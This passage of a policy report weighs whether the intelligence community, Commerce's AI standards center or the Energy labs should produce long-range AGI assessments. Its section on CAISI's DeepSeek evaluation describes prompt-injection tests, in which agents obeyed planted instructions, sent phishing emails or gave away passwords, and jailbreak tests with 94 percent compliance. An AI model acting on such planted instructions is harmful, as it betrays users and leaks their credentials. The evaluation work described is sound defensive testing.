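Until 2025, the National Intelligence Council had a unit for long-range work, the Strategic Futures Group. Its main product was *Global Trends*, a public report that appeared every four or five years from 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The council could therefore publish long-range analysis without producing a National Intelligence Estimate. The column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and greater international migration. An AGI assessment would also have to attempt to estimate the probability and date of what it describes, which is harder than identifying a possibility.

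On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization that eliminated the group. Her team had also rejected the draft of the 2025 edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda and claims that the draft broke professional standards to promote views contrary to the president's national security priorities. But former officials told the New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

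Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the draft. Under the directive, analysts may not advocate a policy, but they may deliver a forecast that makes the president's policy look unwise. Gabbard's team had grounds to send the draft back if it advocated a policy, but punished analysts for doing their job if it only made such a forecast. Either way, ODNI closed the unit instead of ordering a new draft. Analysts asked to forecast AGI would know this and might hesitate to write, for example, that export controls were failing or that fast deployment was making a serious accident likely.

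The reorganization went well beyond one group. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), a senior official told reporters that ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Gabbard took office in February 2025, had about 1,500 by mid-August, and planned to keep about 1,300. That would be a cut of about 35 percent, but ODNI claimed more than 40 percent in its news release (2025) and nearly 50 percent in its fact sheet. Gabbard also abolished the External Research Council, a group of senior advisers, and told the agencies' advanced research arm to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts. An AGI assessment would have needed both outside experts and long-term research.

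In June 2026, Acting Director Pulte dismissed or moved out roughly 50 more career and political staff in less than a week, including a deputy director (DiMolfetta 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). That would be about 4 percent of the staff ODNI had planned to keep, though it is unclear how many were analysts. Jay Clayton became director on August 3, the third person to run ODNI in 2026.

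The National Intelligence Council survived, although Gabbard had removed its leaders in 2025. It took over work on foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats from three ODNI centers, and in early 2026 it prepared the annual threat assessment with all the agencies. Most of the analysts who draft estimates belong to the CIA and the other agencies, so the smaller ODNI can still call on them. But it lacks a staff with the time and the duty to look a decade ahead. A new AGI unit would have to start without the group that used to do such work, inside a council that also has more urgent subjects to cover.

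### What the agencies have said about AI

Recent editions of the agencies' annual unclassified threat assessment are the best public evidence of how they think about advanced AI. ODNI's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, it also said that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people online and support cyberattacks.

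A year later, the agencies treated AI as a strategic subject in its own right. In ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), they called it "a defining technology for the 21st century" and judged that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030. They reported that combatants in recent conflicts had used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They also called advanced chips the foundation of the most advanced research. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that the new edition omitted AI disinformation.

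In the 2026 assessment, the agencies also wrote that people must keep control of the machines and that engineers must reduce the risks of autonomous AI before it is widely deployed. In her Senate statement on the assessment, Gabbard (2026) warned more forcefully of machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests. She added that wide adoption of AI would carry risks even if China overtook the United States. These concerns go beyond the military balance, to which a Pentagon office might confine itself.

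Neither Gabbard's statement nor the assessment's section on AI mentions AGI or estimates when AI might automate research. This is partly because the assessment focuses mainly on threats in the next year. But it also forecasts that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, so the agencies are evidently willing to publish a number nine years ahead when they think they have the evidence. On AI, they gave China's target date but didn't say whether they expected China to meet it. The AI section doesn't use any of the directive's terms for likelihood, although the classified version may well be more precise.

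Members of Congress who oversee the agencies want them to think further ahead. The House intelligence committee warned in a report that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the September 11 attacks (*Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe*, International Business Times, September 2026). A long-range forecasting unit exists partly to prevent that kind of failure, and ODNI had closed its own a year earlier.

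### The American half of the comparison

The strongest argument against housing the assessment in the intelligence community is that intelligence estimates deal with foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service states that they are not net assessments. Other departments are reluctant to share sensitive plans with the many analysts who work on an estimate, and the intelligence agencies traditionally do not study US plans in detail.

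Congress saw the consequences before the 1991 Gulf War. Intelligence assessments in late 1990 predicted that a war with Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators voted against authorizing it largely for that reason. The ground war ended within days, with relatively few American casualties. A former Senate staffer later complained that the intelligence committee had never received "blue team" information, meaning facts about US forces, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. Without such information, the senators could not have predicted how long the war would last, even with a perfect account of the Iraqi army.

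An estimate of Chinese AI would have the same gap. Suppose the agencies correctly forecast that Chinese developers will automate most of their AI research in 2030. If American companies will do so in 2027, the government has a three-year lead to protect and use. If they will also do so in 2030, it has no lead and might want an agreement with China before then. The president could not know from the estimate alone which situation he was in. AI companies hold most of the missing facts, and the law limits what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans.

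Defenders of the agencies can reply that the line between foreign and domestic subjects is already blurred. The agencies' 2026 threat assessment briefly compared the United States with other countries, describing it as the leader in AI innovation. Counterintelligence also gives the agencies a reason to deal with AI companies. In October 2026, prosecutors accused an OpenAI software engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where staff discussed confidential plans. Clayton cited the case when he told CNBC that companies and the government both "need to be wary" of espionage (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). However, accepting a warning about espionage does not commit a company to sharing its research results with the agencies.

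A stronger reply is that Clayton also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, works with AI companies and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Financial Express, an Indian newspaper. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the role as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The official who approves estimates of China's AI therefore also deals regularly with the American side. He could ask for assessments of both countries' AI and take the comparison straight to the president.

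The same arrangement endangers the agencies' independence from policy. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and his task force exists partly to keep the United States ahead. An estimate's conclusions are the director's official position. If analysts found that racing China was making a serious accident more likely, Clayton would have to approve a finding that undercut the policy he coordinates. Under the directive, he should approve it if the analysis is sound, and the ombuds could hear complaints if he did not. But the ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies, and the rejection of *Global Trends* suggests that written standards offer limited protection when a director objects.

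A safer solution would be to give the agencies only the foreign half of the assessment. Congress divided work in a similar way in December 2011, when it passed a defense bill that required the secretary of defense to report on Russian nuclear forces in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. For AGI, the National Intelligence Council could write a yearly estimate of Chinese progress, with probabilities and dissents, while an office that AI companies trust assembled the American evidence. The analysts who combined the two would need access to both sets of secrets and enough understanding of the technology to notice inconsistencies between the two halves.

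## The case for the Commerce Department's AI standards center

CAISI is the most obvious office to assemble the American evidence that the intelligence agencies lack. Its scientists already examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. It also has orders to assess Chinese systems, so it could in principle compare American and Chinese AI. But it is a very small office without a permanent director, and its published evaluations describe existing models.

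### From safety institute to standards center

The office opened in 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute. During the Biden administration, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it, and it tested some models with its British counterpart before their release. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department replaced it with CAISI, according to a notice from the engineering society ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The new center stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

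Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions gave the center more international work. It now assesses the capabilities of US and rival AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international AI competition. It also looks for back doors in rivals' models, meaning hidden ways to make them misbehave, and opposes foreign regulation that would burden US companies.

The instructions also narrowed the range of risks. A 2024 presidential memorandum had tried to make the institute responsible for voluntary testing for discrimination, bias and the safety of individuals and groups, according to the America First Policy Institute. CAISI now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude much of an AGI assessment, because nobody can yet demonstrate what would happen if AI systems did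 most AI research. The instruction to assess international competition gives analysts a better basis for looking ahead.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended many more jobs for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute's summary lists fifteen, including testing Chinese models for Communist Party bias, helping to set security standards for data centers, and working with the Pentagon's research agency on ways to understand and control AI systems. One job, working with other agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, would directly help a long-range analyst, but none of the fifteen is to produce forecasts. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed tracking US-China competition as one of the center's five focus areas.

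### A small office without a statute

The office changed its name again after Trump's September 2026 order on vocabulary. Its official page is titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its duties are essentially the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center's leadership has changed more than its duties. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it. According to the Washington Post, the White House had realized that he used to work for Anthropic (summarized in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July. A Commerce official said everyone had understood that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director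 and still held both jobs in November.

It is also uncertain who directs the staff. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October the White House planned to move three of the center's senior officials into its own offices, reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). CAISI is formally part of Commerce, but the White House appears to have increasing control over it.

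The America First Policy Institute puts CAISI's staff at 20 to 30 full-time employees. The Associated Press has since reported departures, so the current number may be lower. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much funding.

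CAISI has operated without a statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could abolish it much as Hegseth abolished ONA. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill, H.R. 9363, unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

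The other proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would formally establish CAISI and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the center. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws on the development of AI models, which makes it much more contentious than a bill about one small office. The narrower bill therefore looks easier to enact, although it offers a fifth of the money.

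### What the evaluations measure

CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese models appeared on September 30, 2025. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

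The differences in security were larger. Testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on leading US models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulated environment. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. The staff also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. An analyst comparing national power would need adoption figures like this as well as test scores.

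An evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, came closer to long-range assessment because CAISI placed the model on a trend line. The table shows selected results from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
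| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Repairing software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the overall score with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. The staff find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results and convert them to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of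 the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. The first three tests in the table, which DeepSeek had not reported, account for much of the difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on those tests, compared with 3 to 7 points on the other three. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that favored its model, or the model may have been trained on some of the public questions. The unreported tests may also be hard enough to separate models that all do well on easier ones. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

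NIST's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found gaps shorter than eight months. It rates the overall capabilities of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Two models from different companies are too few to show that China is catching up, but they show that the gap depends on the skill. The four-month figure is more relevant to officials worried about cyberattacks.

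### How the agencies share the testing

CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but testers can't assess some dangerous abilities without classified information. For example, they need to know secret details of nuclear weapon design to judge whether a model can help with it. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute therefore set up an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with members from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and health departments.

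The center's current instructions describe the same division of labor without naming the task force. CAISI deals with the companies and works with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies to develop test methods and carry out evaluations. Specialists elsewhere can supply knowledge of weapons or hacking, and CAISI's staff can turn it into a test that gives comparable results for different models. Some of the private benchmarks in the first DeepSeek evaluation came from partnerships with other agencies and universities.

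This arrangement spares each department from negotiating separately with every AI company, but the center has a small staff. The America First Policy Institute reports that the center's size limits its ability to handle a growing number of requests from other agencies, including the intelligence agencies. A long-range project with no deadline would compete with those requests for the same people.

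### The civilian office closest to the models

Supporters of CAISI can argue that it already does the hardest part of the work, which is building relationships with AI companies and judging what they say. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have long experience comparing rivals, but they would have to develop those relationships and that expertise. CAISI has agreements with the companies, and most of its staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning specialists. Some have worked at leading AI companies. The America First Policy Institute considers it the government's densest concentration of AI talent.

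Access to the models matters because companies' public claims are a poor basis for a forecast. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation shows how far a developer's results can differ from an outsider's. If an American company reported that AI did 60 percent of its research, an outsider might likewise arrive at a different figure. CAISI's staff are used to asking which tasks a developer counted and repeating the test under their own conditions. They could also see an unreleased model's results months before outsiders could test it, so a forecast could start from more recent evidence.

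Because CAISI is a civilian body, housing the assessment there would address the main objection to putting it in the Pentagon. CAISI's analysts could treat an accident that hurt both the United States and China as serious even if it left the military balance unchanged. Companies also have less to fear from sharing bad news with CAISI because it does not license or regulate AI.

The center also has unusually broad political support. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and backing. The House committee on China wrote in 2025 that the center had a role in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" security risks from Chinese AI, and at least the predicting is work that a long-range assessor would do.

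### The plan for a much larger center

The most detailed plan for enlarging the office is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo written by a policy fellow, with figures from mid-2025. It proposes keeping the center in the Commerce Department, under the working name CAISI+, and organizing it around three functions.

The first function of CAISI+ would be to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception or seeking power. The second would be to conduct and fund research on making AI reliable and controllable. The third, emergency assessment, would change the center's standing the most. Congress would make the director the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put warnings into the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, and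 call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

Between 40 and 60 percent of the staff would do technical research and evaluations, and 25 to 35 percent would work on security, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses. Another 10 to 15 percent would work on policy and strategy, and the rest would be support staff. The memo proposes 80 to 150 technical staff, several times CAISI's current workforce.

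Much of the setup cost is for secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Rivals would want to steal these, so the center could not safely hold them without a sufficiently secure site. The federation wants a facility with no outside network connection that could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It could be fairly small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Until the facility was ready, the center would borrow classified computers from the Energy Department.

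| Plan | Money per year | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $10 million | No statute |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Permanent place in law |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Formal establishment |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Authorization by Congress |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million for setup | Five-year authorization, then permanent for core functions |

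The federation hoped that work would start at once and that the center would reach full capacity by early 2027. CAISI's budget has not grown since, so that date is no longer realistic. The plan is also less suited to long-range assessment than its size suggests. It would give the director an excellent way to report an emergency, but that channel would not suit an analyst's warning about trouble expected in 2031. With a total staff of 150, about 15 to 22 people would work on policy and strategy, and they would also have to lead the center and deal with other agencies and foreign governments. The federation's later forum report would leave contingency planning to its proposed coordination hub, which suggests that not all of its experts see such planning as an evaluator's job.

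### Forecasting from test scores

The main objection to housing the assessment at CAISI is that testing today's models does not show where AI will be in five years. CAISI's defenders can reply that repeated tests show how fast AI is changing. For the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, CAISI staff drew trend lines for both countries from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and anyone could extend those lines. The America First Policy Institute's example of the power shortage relies on the same reasoning.

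The reply is good for a year or two but weaker after that, partly because models come to score near the top of existing tests. All four models in the table scored at least 90 percent in competition mathematics, so that test can measure little further progress. CAISI can add harder tests and use the statistical method to link them to the old ones. But a harder mathematics test would not measure whether AI can choose a good research problem or run a project for months.

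A gap measured in months can also mislead officials, because it can stay the same while the difference in capability grows. Suppose US models improve by 300 points a year on CAISI's scale. An eight-month lead would then equal 200 points, which triples the odds of solving a task. If automated research doubled the pace, the same eight months would equal 400 points and multiply the odds by nine.

The trend lines, which cover publicly released models, also can't show whether Chinese developers keep up by using smuggled chips, copying American models or finding better methods. Each explanation implies a different future and a different policy, so an assessor has to investigate the causes, using test scores as only one piece of the evidence.

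### Unwelcome findings

CAISI relies on companies to share their unreleased models voluntarily, so its staff might soften a finding, or never look for it, to avoid losing access. Some critics told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. They also worried about political pressure from the White House.

The published reports offer some reassurance, because CAISI has released two findings that did not suit an administration that wants the world to use American AI. In September 2025, Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and CAISI found that one US model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. But seven months later CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026 it said that GLM-5.2 was probably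 the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) when it was released.

But these findings are about Chinese companies, which have no agreement with CAISI to withdraw from. A harder test would be reporting that a leading American company could not control its own models. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press said more broadly that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing that carries the center's new name. All the individual models named on the list since June 2025 are Chinese, although a joint exercise with the British institute in the summer of 2026 may have covered others.

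Companies also have reasons to stay. OpenAI's lobbying for more money for the center suggests that it sees some benefit in government tests, and a company that withdrew after a bad result would attract suspicion. Mandatory reporting, as in the House draft, would further reduce the center's dependence on companies' goodwill. The federation suggests studying whether the government needs the power to demand documents, as crash investigators can. But each such power would make CAISI more like a regulator, and companies might then tell it only what the law required.

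A long-range assessor could avoid part of this problem by reporting privately and combining companies' data, so that no finding exposed a single firm. That would protect it better from industry than from the White House, because officials can suppress confidential findings more easily. The removal of Burns also suggests that a director can lose the post even over a past job at a particular company.

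### From evaluator to assessor

CAISI would need several additions to do long-range assessment, and most of them concern people and instructions more than computers.

| Part of the job | What CAISI has | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Orders to assess demonstrable risks and the state of competition | An explicit duty to forecast several years ahead, preferably in law |
| Company data | Access to models for testing | Regular confidential reports on computing plans and automated research |
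| Foreign data | Tests of released Chinese models | Intelligence on chips and unreleased models, and a say in what the agencies collect |
| Staff | Mostly technical specialists | Forecasters, economists and China analysts with no testing duties |
| Product | Reports on individual models | A regular net assessment, with probabilities and a record of past errors |
| Independence | An acting director and informal White House supervision | A director with a fixed term and a right to deliver findings unchanged |

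The separate staff matters most because, if the same 25 people tested models and wrote forecasts, testing a new model with a dangerous ability would always take priority over writing a paper about 2031. Adding a unit on the scale of ONA, at $10 million to $20 million a year, would double or triple CAISI's present budget, so the $20 million in H.R. 9363 would barely cover the cheapest version and leave nothing for more testing.

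The forecasters would also need some separation from the center's promotional work. CAISI has instructions to help US companies compete and to secure American dominance of international standards. An analyst might conclude that Chinese standards were likely to prevail, or that faster adoption at home was raising the risk of an accident. Either conclusion would mean that the center's own policy was failing or doing harm.

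Before Congress acts, CAISI could try out the work by adding a dated forecast to each evaluation. In May 2026, for example, its staff could have estimated a score range for the best downloadable Chinese model a year later and named events that would raise or lower the score, such as a large illegal shipment of chips. The next evaluations, using the same scale, would show how accurate the forecasts had been.

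## The case for the Energy Department's national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories already run secure computers, which an enlarged CAISI would have to borrow or build. They also have thousands of scientists with security clearances and long experience judging foreign weapons from incomplete evidence. A bill in the Senate would have the department test the most advanced AI models and report to Congress every year on what they might lead to. The main doubts are whether weapons scientists understand AI well enough, and whether a department that promotes AI for science can judge it fairly.

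### Who runs the laboratories

The department's 17 national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never passed. The government owns the sites, but contractors run 16 of the laboratories and employ their staff, so the main federal pay scale does not apply to those employees.

Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly separate agency inside the department. Since the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, the three laboratories have assessed aging weapons by combining old test data, smaller experiments and simulations on classified supercomputers.

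The department is also part of the intelligence community. Its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence works with intelligence units at the laboratories, where an analyst with a secret report on a foreign reactor can ask a reactor designer at the same laboratory what it means. Few other parts of the government have intelligence analysts and working scientists so close together.

### Assessing foreign weapons programs

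In September 1949 a US Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the North Pacific. Scientists at Los Alamos and elsewhere analyzed it and found that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in late August. They could interpret the dust because Americans had built a similar bomb. The CIA's forecasters had done much worse, judging in July that the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

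Livermore made this kind of work permanent in 1965, when it set up Z Division to help the intelligence agencies assess the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs. Part of the job is working out the physical limits on what a program can produce. A typical plutonium-production reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it generates. If satellite images of the cooling system suggest 25 megawatts, and the reactor runs for 300 days a year, it can make about 7.5 kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs.

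An analyst can set similar limits on a secret AI program. Suppose an informant reports that a Chinese company has 100,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days, the company can train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. But nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce an AI system that can do most AI research, whereas weapons designers know how much plutonium a bomb needs.

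The department's experts were also right in a technical dispute with the CIA in 2002. Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Energy Department specialists concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to that use and were more likely for artillery rockets. The National Intelligence Estimate that October recorded their doubts but adopted the CIA's view. Despite being right about the tubes, the department wrongly agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

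### Nuclear secrets and commercial AI

NNSA supplies the classified knowledge needed to test AI models for nuclear risk. Anthropic disclosed in November 2024 that NNSA had begun testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret setting that April. In such a setting, specialists with clearances can question a model and compare its answers with what they know.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with NNSA on a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as homework about reactors. NNSA's experts wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used it to build the filter. The company reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests, but it relied heavily on artificial conversations, so the figure may not hold for real users. Still, the project let NNSA use secret knowledge to improve a commercial product without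 exposing the secrets. An AGI assessment would also need a way for the government to use companies' secrets in a forecast without revealing them to competitors.

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want to make testing AI models for nuclear risks compulsory. Their ATOMIC Act would cover developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, a local radio report. The laboratories would test whether a model revealed sensitive nuclear information, got around its safeguards, deceived people or behaved unpredictably in high-stakes settings. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year program. The tests for deception and unpredictability would be useful well beyond nuclear weapons, but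 like CAISI's evaluations, they would cover only existing models.

The laboratories also use companies' models in their own research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Researchers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee connected Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates variations of existing code, to the Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, said the system had cut some work from months or even years to days (MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*).

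This kind of experience could give an assessor evidence that is otherwise hard to get, because the laboratories could record how long the same task takes with and without AI. Hernandez's account falls short of such evidence, since it concerns one type of task and experts still had to define the goals and check the code. AI may also help more or less with scientific software than with AI research.

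### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, runs the program. The department is building a platform to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data, according to its *Genesis Mission* page.

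The department received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 297 projects in the first year. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) completed the list in October with 18 awards. Oak Ridge leads nine projects and contributes to 32 more. The table combines funding figures from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* and AIP, a federation of physics societies.

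| Funding | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department money for research awards | Over $250 million | Announced in July |
| Commitments from about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Pledged |
| Commitments from industry | $2.5 billion | Pledged, much of it as computing and access to models |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
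| Senate draft for Genesis work in three department offices, fiscal 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Not yet law |

The department and its laboratories are operating under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the Genesis Mission, and he told Axios in June that the program needs a bipartisan law to survive changes of government. Critics find the program's ambitions hard to reconcile with other cuts. For example, the administration proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7 percent for fiscal 2026, according to AIP. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

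Genesis would help an AGI assessor most by adding computers. The timeline the Department of Energy (2026) presented in March includes Lux, built with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, built with Oracle and Nvidia. With enough time on such machines, assessors could repeat a company's tests at scale instead of relying on its results. But they would have to compete for that time with hundreds of scientific projects. Gil himself has pointed to a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

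The program's main goal is to double scientific productivity by 2035, but there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so outsiders would struggle to check a claim of success. Any forecaster who predicts something without an agreed measure faces the same problem. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to require clarity about the program's concrete goals before supporting it (IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*).

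### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would create a duty to assess where AI is heading, which neither Genesis nor the nuclear tests involve.

The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per model weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data, so a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That could take years, while developers learn to get the same ability from less computing.

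The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The second criterion is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the threshold is lower than most researchers would set for superintelligence.

Developers would have to take part in the program and hand over what the secretary requested. This could include a model's underlying code, training data, weights and interface software, as well as details of its training and design. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, even by releasing its files for anyone to download. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The duty would begin when a developer took steps to start training, so the department could learn about a model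 long before its release. But the list does not clearly cover plans for later models or the share of a company's research that AI already does, and a forecaster needs both.

Despite its penalties, the program would not be a licensing system, because a model would not have to pass any test. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had performed alarmingly. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentator's blog, still calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because of its compulsory reporting and fines, and predicts that it would grow into active regulation. Companies would probably see it the same way. The bill also lacks specific protection for trade secrets, which the ATOMIC Act would provide.

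The secretary would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Its staff would run classified tests, including attacks that match the skill of sophisticated criminals or spies, and arrange outside assessments where feasible. They would look for loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, deception, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition or jobs. They would then give each developer a formal report and plan how to contain the risks they found.

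The long-range duty comes next. Within 360 days of enactment the secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, and would update it at least once a year. The plan would have to:

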